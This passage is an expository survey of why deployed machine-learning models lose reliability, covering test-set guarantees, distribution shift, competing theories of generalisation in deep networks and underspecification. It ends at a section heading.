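# Why deployed machine-learning systems lose reliability: generalisation, distribution shift and organisational factors

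## Test scores, deployment and the three explanations of failure

Machine learning makes software from examples. A developer collects past cases with the right answer to each, and an algorithm searches for a function (the model) that reproduces those answers. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read X-rays, and mail providers use them to filter spam. Before deploying a model, developers usually measure how often it is right on cases they kept out of training, but this score can be a poor guide to how well the model works in use. The survey *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan, 2024) opens with models that are impressively accurate under training conditions and then fail, sometimes spectacularly, in real settings.

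Researchers explain such failures in three ways. Some point to the lack of an accepted theory of when modern models do well on unseen cases. Others point to differences between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. A third group looks at the organisations that build models and act on their output. Each explanation concerns a different step between a test score and a good result.

### Learning from examples

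In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, the developer has pairs of an input x and an outcome y. For a spam filter, x is the text of an email and y is the label "spam" or "not spam". The standard theory assumes that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each pair is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution, the training distribution P. No one can observe P directly, so the developer has only the pairs drawn from it.

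A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. In plain classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss is the average loss over the training data, and the risk is the expected loss over a whole distribution. With the 0/1 loss, the risk on P is the chance that the model mislabels a fresh case from P, and its accuracy on P is one minus the risk.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, find today's machine-learning practice surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s. They describe the Perceptron of 1957, a machine with 400 photosensors that sorted small images into two classes and adjusted its coefficients after each mistake.

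Training loss alone is a poor guide to risk. A lookup table that stores every training email with its label has zero training loss but can't classify a new email. Any search through many candidate functions has a milder form of this problem, called overfitting, because it tends to select functions that fit accidents of the sample. Developers guard against overfitting by splitting the data. They choose the model with a training set and estimate its risk with a held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Grote and colleagues note that the cases held out for testing could otherwise have helped developers find a better model.

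### What a test score guarantees

Take a finished model f and n test cases from P. Score each case 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and call the average the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the test error can stray from the risk:

$$\Pr\left(|\text{test error} - \text{risk on } P| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

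The inequality applies because, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out, the errors of a fixed classifier on i.i.d. cases are themselves i.i.d. Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated chance of failure δ and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69 and the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 94% of the test cases right, its true accuracy on P lies between 92.6% and 95.4%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The bound is cautious because it holds for every possible error rate. At a 6% error rate and with 10,000 cases, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about half a point.

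The 95% applies to the procedure before anyone draws the test cases. An unlucky draw can give a misleading result, and the formula provides no way to tell when this has happened.

The formula also does not depend on how f was trained or how many parameters it has. A test score measures performance, which can be done without a theory of why the model generalises. The lack of such a theory therefore does not weaken the guarantee, but the guarantee can fail if any of its three premises is false.

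First, the test cases have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 cases are X-rays of 500 patients, with 20 images per patient, and the model gets each patient's images either all right or all wrong. The test then has only 500 independent results, so the margin is 6.1 points instead of 1.4.

The second premise is that the test cases come from the deployment distribution, Q, which is the distribution of cases the model handles in use. Developers commonly get their test set by splitting one dataset at random, so it is a sample from P. Where Q differs from P, Hoeffding's inequality can't be used to predict how much accuracy will change, or even whether it will rise or fall. For models trained on something like the whole internet, Grote and colleagues doubt that the old vocabulary still works, because it is unclear what would count as an unseen case or as a case from outside the training distribution.

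Third, the test set must have played no part in choosing the model. Strictly, this means that a team can use a test set only once. Teams do reuse test sets, and the harm depends on how they choose the models they test. If they fix T candidate models in advance and test them all, the required number of cases becomes ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), a formula from *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). With 10,000 cases, going from one model to 100 widens the margin only from 1.4 points to 2.0. But if they design each new model in response to the last test score, the formula no longer holds, because the later models depend on the test data. A fresh test set at every round restores the guarantee, but a hundred rounds at the same 2.0-point margin would take a million labelled cases.

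Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that adaptive reuse of a test set easily leads to overfitting to it, and they designed a method for reusing one safely. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), a simple adaptive strategy with k models and n test cases can bias the score by as much as √(k/n), which is ten percentage points for 100 models and 10,000 cases. The bias seems smaller in practice. The same paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks still supported progress after years of heavy reuse, and suggests this is because the models people try resemble one another, so a hundred of them amount to far fewer than a hundred separate attempts. Leakage, where information about the test cases gets into training, is a separate and cruder breach of the same premise.

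### From training loss to the result an organisation wants

The risk that matters to a user is the risk on Q. One can write it as a sum:

$$\text{risk on } Q = \text{training loss} + (\text{risk on } P - \text{training loss}) + (\text{risk on } Q - \text{risk on } P)$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is the change in risk between the training and deployment distributions. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel.

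Some invented numbers show what it is good for. A model that reads chest X-rays mislabels 1% of its training images. Its risk on P is 6%, which the developers know to within a point or so from a test set. In the hospital that buys it, it mislabels 15%. So 15 = 1 + 5 + 9: five points of the error come from the generalisation gap and nine from the change of distribution. The developers could have predicted six of the fifteen points from their own data. For the other nine somebody needed labelled images from the hospital. (This last term can also be negative, if the hospital's cases happen to be easier.)

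The hospital, though, wants correct labels only as a means to correct treatment. Out of 1,000 patients, the model mislabels 150. Suppose the radiologists catch 50 of these mistakes but also overrule 80 correct labels. Then 180 patients get the wrong decision, and a fourth term, the distance between the model's risk and the institution's result, adds three percentage points. With the same model and patients, a department whose radiologists caught 100 mistakes and overruled only 20 correct labels would make 70 wrong decisions, an error rate of 7% instead of 18%. Grote and colleagues stress this difference between predictions and decisions. The person who decides is often an expert with evidence of her own, and a test set cannot show whether the model helps her decide better, which ideally requires a randomised trial.

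The loss function may also be a poor measure of what the organisation wants. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that labels every patient healthy is 98% accurate. If it is tested on 10,000 patients, the guarantee still holds, at 98% give or take 1.4 points, even though the model misses all 200 patients who have the disease.

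The decomposition shows where error increases but not why. A nine-point rise in error between P and Q could come from a change in the patients, a model that had learned the wrong features, or a buyer who never checked whether the training images resembled the hospital's own.

### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and calibration

Writers on failed models use these four words loosely, often as synonyms.

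Reliability is the broadest concept. Following a 2022 international technical specification, NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the ability of an item to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and under given conditions. For a machine-learning system, this means performance that stays acceptable for the purpose over the cases and period of actual use. A test score alone does not specify a time interval. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore requires any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim is meant to hold) and documented evidence. That evidence is no longer valid once the model, its data or its tools change.

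The words "as required" matter as much as the time interval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by calling software tools) that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. With the same accuracy, it may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. Philosophers tend to use "reliable" in a less demanding sense. For Vandenburgh, a model is reliable if it produces a high proportion of correct outputs, which is accuracy in the setting of use, and he argues that trust requires more.

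Robustness is stability under a stated range of changes. Grote and colleagues use a definition that Grote had developed with Timo Freiesleben, which requires naming a target, a modifier and a tolerated loss. The target is what should stay stable, the modifier is what changes, and the context determines how far the modifier may change and how much loss is tolerable. For the X-ray model, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the make of scanner, the range the four makes that the hospital owns, and the tolerated loss three percentage points. If accuracy is 94% on the developers' images and at least 92% on each of the four scanners, the model is robust in this sense. If accuracy drops to 85% on one of them, it isn't. Robustness across these four makes doesn't establish robustness to a fifth make or a different population of patients. A model with 60% accuracy on every scanner is also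 fully robust by this definition, but too inaccurate to be useful.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues sort outputs into bins by confidence, calculate the difference between average confidence and the actual success rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size. If a model is 90% confident about 1,000 cases and right on 700 of them, it is off by 20 percentage points in that bin. A calibrated model may still be unable to tell cases apart. In Vandenburgh's disease example, a model that gave every patient a 2% chance of illness would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

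*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) measured five properties of more than 500 image classifiers: ordinary test accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to deliberate manipulation, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs from outside the system's domain. The five were largely independent of one another. This is probably partly because the paper measured robustness as accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy, which adjusts for differences in ordinary accuracy. Raw accuracy under shift followed ordinary accuracy quite closely in two of the three tasks.

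Reliability still lags behind accuracy in newer systems. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks, five times per task. Accuracy improved a great deal over that period, but reliability, which they scored from consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence, improved only slightly. Calibration got noticeably better, but consistency stayed low, as models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The task sets were small, with 165 and 26 tasks. For one model's average over 26 independent tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 27 points. Comparisons of models on the same tasks can be more precise, so the general pattern deserves more confidence than any one model's score.

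### Three explanations, one failure

Grote and colleagues sort the threats to reliability by when they arise: while developers build the model, when it goes into use, and as the surrounding institution adapts to it.

At the development stage, developers lack an accepted theory of why a particular network generalises, and therefore of where it will stop generalising. Classical theory can bound the generalisation gap in advance only for limited families of functions, and deep neural networks come from families far too rich for those bounds to be informative. Developers can still measure the gap on P with a test set.

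At deployment, the problem is the difference between P and Q. The frequency of the inputs, the frequency of the outcomes, or the relation between the two can change. Grote and colleagues add cases where the model's predictions alter the outcomes and cases where an adversary manipulates the inputs. They also count shortcuts as part of this problem. Shortcuts are features that predict the outcome in the training data but not in other settings that matter.

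Their third stage mostly concerns fitting a model's output into the standards of evidence that a clinic, court or laboratory already has. The organisational explanation is usually broader, since organisations also choose the training data, run the tests and decide who checks the system afterwards. Pan and colleagues list unclear escalation paths, undue trust in automation and weak control of changes among the organisational conditions that affect technical failures.

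A single failure can belong to all of the stages, even though they are distinct in principle. Vandenburgh describes a scenario, based on a 2021 study of such models, in which a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images with Covid come from one public dataset and those without it from another. The model does very well on the test set, partly because it tells the two datasets apart by features such as the amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders. It does worse in a new environment.

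The first explanation is that training produced one of many functions that fitted the data, and neither theory nor the test score showed that it was the wrong one. The distribution-shift explanation is that the model relied on the space above the shoulders, which predicted Covid in P but doesn't in Q. The organisational explanation is that someone made the poor decision to take data on sick and healthy people from different sources, and nobody tested the model on the hospital's own patients before it was deployed. All three explanations are true, and changing any one of these causes might have prevented the failure.

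This also happens in systems other than image classifiers. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. The procedure had changed since it was stored, the model's answer didn't show that its source was out of date, and the technician had no reason to check. Retraining the model, updating the document store or requiring a second check before work begins could each fix the problem, but different people are responsible for each.

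## Why there is no accepted theory of generalisation, and whether that matters

Learning theorists have spent decades trying to predict the generalisation gap. They succeeded for small families of functions, but they have several competing accounts for large neural networks and do not agree on which is right. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports no consensus on why networks with far more parameters than data points work so well, and newer work has not settled the matter. Whether anyone should rely on a model that nobody can explain is a separate question from which theory is right.

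### Capacity and uniform convergence

Training loss tends to be lower than the risk on P because the algorithm used the training cases to choose the model. The classical way to bound this gap is to show that, with high probability, training loss is close to risk simultaneously for every function the algorithm could have chosen, so that the bound covers whichever one it picks. Theorists call this uniform convergence.

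For a family of T functions, the calculation is the same as for T candidate models fixed in advance. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function and add up the T chances of failure. With n training cases, the gap for every function in the family is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a bank picks the best of 1,000 possible scoring rules on 100,000 past loans. The margin is 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, whichever rule wins.

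Capacity is the richness of a family of functions, and the crudest way to measure it is to count the functions. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives a margin of 14.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no possible error rate. Reducing the margin even to 1 would take 11 million images.

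Finer measures of capacity are based on what the functions can do. The VC dimension is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in the plane, because a line can separate any three points that aren't in a row, however they are labelled, but no set of four points can be separated under every labelling. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the family matches random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. The bound on the gap is this number plus a small sampling term. A family that can't fit noise scores low on both measures and can't overfit by much.

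### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gave training images random labels and found that large convolutional networks, a standard design for images, could still fit them. With ten classes, a network trained on random labels should get only 10% of new cases right, so its generalisation gap is about 90 points. The same kind of network generalises well when trained on the true labels. As Wilson recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the result seemed to contradict theory based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and a 2021 follow-up paper took the same view.

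Uniform convergence gives no useful bound for a family of functions that can fit every labelling of the training inputs, because the family's Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound is therefore above 1. The bound is also the same for true and random labels, since it depends only on the family and the inputs, even though the actual gaps differ enormously. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning even if one counts only the functions that training reaches.

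Networks can also fit a mixture of true and false labels perfectly and still do reasonably well on new cases, which researchers call benign overfitting. Another finding is double descent, in which test error falls as the number of parameters grows, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Textbooks had led people to expect only the first fall and the rise.

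A linear model shows how the second fall in error can happen. With exactly as many parameters as data points, typically only one setting of the parameters fits every point, noise included, and it may need huge coefficients to do so. With more parameters than points, infinitely many settings fit, and the usual least-squares method picks the one with the smallest coefficients overall. Adding parameters makes more settings fit, so the size of the smallest solution cannot increase and often shrinks, and smaller coefficients tend to give a smoother function. Wilson traces reports of double descent back to 1989, long before deep learning.

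### Simplicity as the explanation

Wilson holds that none of this is mysterious or special to neural networks. He thinks generalisation depends on which functions the learner prefers among those that fit the data, and that the size of the family of functions hardly matters. His running example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient on x to the tenth is penalised 1,024 times as much as a constant of the same size. Such a polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one, yet it can also fit pure noise. He also reports that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the result with partly false labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

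Mingard and colleagues tested the preference for simplicity in a setting small enough to count every possible function. They trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible combinations, and used 64 for training and 64 for testing. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Networks with small initial weights strongly favoured simple functions and generalised well when the target was simple. Increasing the spread of the initial weights eightfold weakened this preference, and the networks did significantly worse on simple targets even though they still fit the training data perfectly. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets, which shows that the preference helps only when the target is simple. The experiment is good evidence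 because it changed the preference itself, though only in tiny systems.

#### The bound

Wilson's formal argument uses bounds that are decades old. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Uniform convergence shares the tolerated chance of failure δ equally among the functions. Now share it in proportion to the weights, so that h gets δ·w(h). If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

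$$\text{risk of } h \text{ on } P \;\le\; \text{training loss of } h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{w(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. The family can be infinite if its members can be listed, and functions with higher weight get a narrower margin. Wilson gives high weight to functions with short descriptions. If a network fits into a file of C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, then ln(1/w(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

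Suppose a network compresses to C = 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes, and there are a million independent training examples. Then C ln 2 is 69,315, 2 ln C adds 23, and ln(1/0.05) adds 3. Dividing the sum by two million and taking the square root gives 0.186, so the gap between training error and risk on P is at most about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the training error is 2%, the risk is at most 21%. For a network that compresses only to 10 million bits, the margin is 1.86, which is vacuous because the risk cannot exceed 1. The calculation does not use the number of parameters.

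The bound is also correctly vacuous for random labels, from which no network can generalise. A network that reproduces random labels from ten classes has to store about 3.3 bits per training example, because no shorter code for them exists. This makes the margin about 1.07, which exceeds 1, regardless of the number of examples. The bound can still be informative when a network does generalise. In their 2021 follow-up, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had required any proposed measure to distinguish these two cases.

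PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single function to a probability distribution over functions. They replace ln(1/w(h)) with a measure of how far the final distribution is from the prior, a distribution chosen in advance. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% probability, limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%. Wilson also cites later bounds that are informative for language models with billions of parameters.

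#### Whether the bound explains anything

No one disputes the theorem. The dispute is over whether a small value of the bound explains why a network generalises.

Under the simple formula above, a margin of ten points on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, would require compressing the network to about 1,400 bits, or fewer than 180 characters of plain text. Published bounds use sharper formulas but still depend on drastic compression, which damages the network. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, analysed the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and found that the compressed network makes many mistakes on its own training data. Its training error rises with the size of the training set and comes close to the test error, while the complexity term stays almost flat, both on CIFAR-10 and on an easy dataset of handwritten digits. The bound is therefore tight mostly because of the compressed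 network's training error, and it doesn't explain the success of the original network, which makes almost no training errors.

In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. They prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much weight the prior gives to functions with low training loss. The guarantee can be tight only if the prior gives those functions a fair amount of weight. Researchers often get such a prior by learning it from part of the training data, but the resulting guarantee is usually close to what they would get from the much simpler procedure of training on that part and testing on the rest.

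Both objections leave unexplained why training finds the functions that a sensible prior would have favoured. Wilson answers that large networks and real-world data both lean towards simplicity. He supports this with experiments, but says it is an open question why larger networks lean more strongly.

Part of that question is whether the preference comes from the network's design or from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Wilson favours the design, because he thinks that parameter settings that generalise vastly outnumber those that only fit the training data, so almost any search would find one. His evidence includes a 2022 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until a setting fitted the data and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.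 *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein later pointed to confounding factors in that experiment and found that random drawing worked less well than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

Alexander and colleagues then proved results for matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. Random drawing gets worse as width grows, until it does no better than ignoring the training data, but it improves as depth grows, until it is perfect. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) is more favourable to Wilson's claim. If a network of width W and depth D is drawn at random from all those that fit the data, and a much smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the same data, the large network's error shrinks roughly as wdWD/n, where n is again the number of training cases. The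 two papers are compatible, because this bound also grows with W and becomes vacuous if the network is too wide for the amount of data. Gradient descent seems to matter in some designs and not in others, so Wilson's claim is probably too general.

### A signal channel and a reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyse how a network changes during training instead of bounding the trained network's error. Their main tool is the tangent kernel, a table whose entries measure how far a small training step on one example moves the network's output on another. For infinitely wide networks this table stays fixed during training, so theorists can solve the learning process exactly (*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, 2026). In practical networks the table changes as the network learns new features, and Litman and Guo's theory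 allows for this.

Suppose, for example, that two training X-rays are identical and show a healthy patient, but one is labelled 0 for healthy and the other is mistakenly labelled 1 for ill. The network has to give both the same output. Training can move that output to 0.5, the average of the labels, but it can't remove the training error that remains because the labels disagree. No parameter changed to reduce that remaining error, so it can't affect the output for any other image. The mistake still did some harm, because the shared output should have been 0.

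Litman and Guo generalise this to all the training outputs together. They add up how much each direction in the space of outputs contributed to reducing the loss over a training run. The directions that contributed form the signal channel, and those that contributed nothing form the reservoir. They prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test output. Noise in the signal channel can do harm, but they argue that training limits the harm. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. The random part of the noise largely cancels out and grows only with the square root of training time, and any remaining average push from the noise shrinks as the training set grows. On this account, overfitting is benign when the noise lies in the reservoir, and double descent occurs because noise moves between the reservoir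 and the signal channel as the network grows.

The result about the reservoir needs only a smooth network and a smooth, convex loss, but other parts of the theory assume more. The exact formula linking changes in training outputs to changes in test outputs requires a squared loss, whereas classifiers commonly use a different one. The argument about noise requires that swapping individual training examples hardly changes the parameter updates. The results about risk require training examples drawn from one distribution and batches independent of the training history. The second condition fails once training reuses data.

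In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, far outside the range the older theory covers. The formula still reproduced the changes in test outputs with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. Litman and Guo also derive a training rule that updates a parameter only if its average gradient over a batch is large enough relative to the gradient's variation within the batch. On a modular arithmetic task, a network trained with this rule reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. For a small language model trained on preference data with 30% of the labels swapped, the rule raised final accuracy from 0.566 to 0.641.

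These are small systems, and a rule can work for reasons other than the theory behind it. Networks that fit all their training data are also a problem for the theory. Under squared loss, a network with zero training loss has no error left in the reservoir, so for the networks in the random-label experiment, the explanation has to rest on directions in which training reduced the loss only a little. In those directions, the proof limits the effect on test outputs but does not make it zero. One can also compute the channel and the reservoir only from a completed training run. No independent tests of the theory seem to have appeared yet.

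### A theory still to come

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict such a theory but acknowledge that "our understanding remains primitive". Practitioners still discover training methods largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work. The researchers base their optimism on partial successes. Theorists have solved some simplified networks completely. Simple empirical scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data. Engineers can carry some training settings over from small models to large ones, and quite different networks behave alike. Simon and colleagues expect these results to grow into a "mechanics" of learning that accurately predicts average behaviour, and they care less about worst-case guarantees.

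Simon and colleagues disagree with Wilson less than their papers' titles suggest. Wilson says that he doesn't consider deep learning fully understood, and he lists how networks learn useful representations of their inputs among the things that remain unclear. They differ mainly over what counts as an explanation. Wilson is satisfied with a bound that one can evaluate on a trained network and that separates learning from memorising. Simon and colleagues want to predict what a network will do from its architecture, data and training rule. Wilson's bound falls short of that standard because one has to train and compress the network before calculating it.

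### How researchers test the candidates

A measure that explains the generalisation gap should at least rise and fall with it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared more than 40 complexity measures with the gaps they observed. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that a measure can do well on average but fail under particular changes of settings, and looked for measures that hold up under all of them. Zhang and Louis conclude from these comparisons that no single measure explains generalisation under every change of settings. They add that such comparisons often checked only whether the measure and the gap moved in the same direction, which is a lenient test.

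Zhang and Louis use a stricter test of their own, in which they make a small change to training that barely affects test error and check whether the measure also barely changes. One leading candidate is the path norm, roughly the combined strength of all routes through the network from input to output. They computed it for the image network ResNet-50, trained on small pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm was around 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and followed no steady trend. Cutting that optimiser's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000. The path norm can't be tracking the cause of generalisation, because it changed a millionfold while test error hardly changed.

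A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although these datasets differ greatly in difficulty for networks. The best measure was a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights would fit the training data. It ranked the datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as data increased. Some of its stability comes from omitting factors that may matter, because its definition excludes the optimiser and Zhang and Louis compute it with an approximation that leaves out feature learning.

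Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, report the most impressive correlation so far, above 0.9 between their measure and the generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divide the training data into blocks, train on the first few, record how badly the model predicts the labels of the next block, and repeat until the data run out. They then subtract the final model's loss on the whole training set from the total. The method needs no separate test data, but every block except the first serves as a small test set for a model trained on the earlier ones. A close match with the generalisation error is therefore less surprising than it would be for a measure computed from the weights alone.

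### Does a missing theory make models unreliable?

Even models with a good theory can become unreliable in use, so the lack of a theory does not explain the problem. The bank's scoring rule, chosen from 1,000 candidates, has one of the tightest guarantees that learning theory offers, but a recession that changes which borrowers repay would still ruin it.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because the held-out guarantee needs no theory. That guarantee is also tighter than current theory provides. Its margin for ten thousand test images is 1.4 percentage points, while the compression bound for CIFAR-10 allowed an error rate of up to 16.6%. If a network gets all ten thousand right, its error rate on P is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the main drawback of testing is the data it uses, as developers typically set aside 10 to 35%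 of what they have. With a sharp enough theory, they could train on all of it, which is valuable where data are scarce but has little to do with failures in use.

Most of the theories also assume that P and Q are the same. Wilson's bound and Madhow and Wang's rates both limit the risk on the distribution that produced the training data. For the X-ray model described earlier, a perfect theory of the gap would have explained only the part of the error that the developers could measure anyway. Some bounds allow P and Q to differ, but they need further assumptions about how the two are related.

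Litman and Guo's reservoir is a partial exception, because error in it can't affect the output for any image, from any hospital. This protects the model from some of the noise in its training labels, but doesn't help if the pattern the model learned doesn't hold in the new hospital.

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky argue that statistical learning theory can't justify the belief that the data a system meets in use will resemble its test data. People infer this themselves, and using the theory to support the inference would be circular, because the theory assumes that all the cases come from one distribution.

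### What a theory would add

A theory would still be useful for predicting performance before testing. Companies already use scaling laws to make some of these predictions when dividing a computing budget between model size and data. Rare failures are a harder case. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a failure, and that many may not be available in medicine or aviation. An engineer who could derive the failure rate from how the system works would need far fewer test cases.

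A theory that predicted which features a network will learn would do more for reliability in use. None of the accounts above provides one, and two of them count a shortcut as a success. The Covid model discussed earlier, for example, relied on the empty space above the patient's shoulders. Under Wilson's bound, a short rule about that space gets the same margin as an equally short rule about the lungs, and both margins are correct on P. If the rule about the space is shorter, a learner biased towards simple rules will favour it. In Litman and Guo's terms, the space is signal because it pushes the parameters in the same direction in every batch.

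Researchers have the beginnings of an answer. In the fixed-kernel version of Litman and Guo's theory, a network first learns the patterns to which its kernel responds most strongly, which gives a rough order of learning. Simon and colleagues want their mechanics to cover a network's internal representations as well as its error rate. A developer able to predict from the data and the architecture that the network would use the space above the shoulders could have changed the images before training.

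## Models with equal test scores that behave differently in use

Two networks with the same design, training data and test score can rely on different features and therefore behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identify this as a key reason models fail after deployment.

A training pipeline is the procedure that turns data into a model, including the architecture, the optimiser and their settings. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with about the same risk on the training distribution P. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on the deployment distribution Q, because the developer can't use a test set from P to choose between them. The outcome then depends on details that nobody chose for their effect on Q,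 such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Structural conflict differs from underspecification in that the most accurate model on P has to use a misleading feature. Suppose a feature raises accuracy by two points on P and lowers it by ten on Q. Any pipeline that succeeds in maximising accuracy on P will use the feature, so every retrained copy will have the same defect, and removing the feature will lower the test score. Under underspecification, some model without the defect scores equally well on the test. Retrained copies may then differ in how badly they fail, and the developer can require better behaviour without giving up accuracy on P.

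### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. Infected people remain infectious for D days on average, and each would infect β others per day if everyone were susceptible. The number of infected people changes at the rate

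$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

At the start, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Case counts from the first weeks determine this difference, but not β or D individually.

Take β = 0.5 with D = 5 days, and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days. The growth rates are 0.5 − 0.2 and 0.4 − 0.1, both 0.3 a day, so in both epidemics infections double every 2.3 days. But early in the first epidemic each patient infects 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 others, and early in the second 0.4 × 10 = 4. This product is the reproduction number R₀. Infections stop growing when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀, and solving the equations for that moment gives

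$$\text{peak share infected} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

The peak is about 23% of the population in the first epidemic and 40% in the second. In a city of a million people, that is a difference of 170,000 patients at once.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early data by gradient descent, and found that the starting value of D largely determined the forecast. Two of their fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The equations were exactly right in this simulation, so the forecasts differed only because the early data contained too little information to determine β and D. Epidemiologists get that information from studies of how long patients remain infectious, which help to estimate D, and from data on contacts between people, which help to estimate β.

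The same is true of networks with more parameters than data points, because many parameter settings fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer is drawn at random and then kept fixed. Two draws of that layer give the same risk on P, but a small input shift designed against one can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Each draw is vulnerable to shifts in a different direction, so none is safe against all shifts.

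### Retraining with only the seed changed

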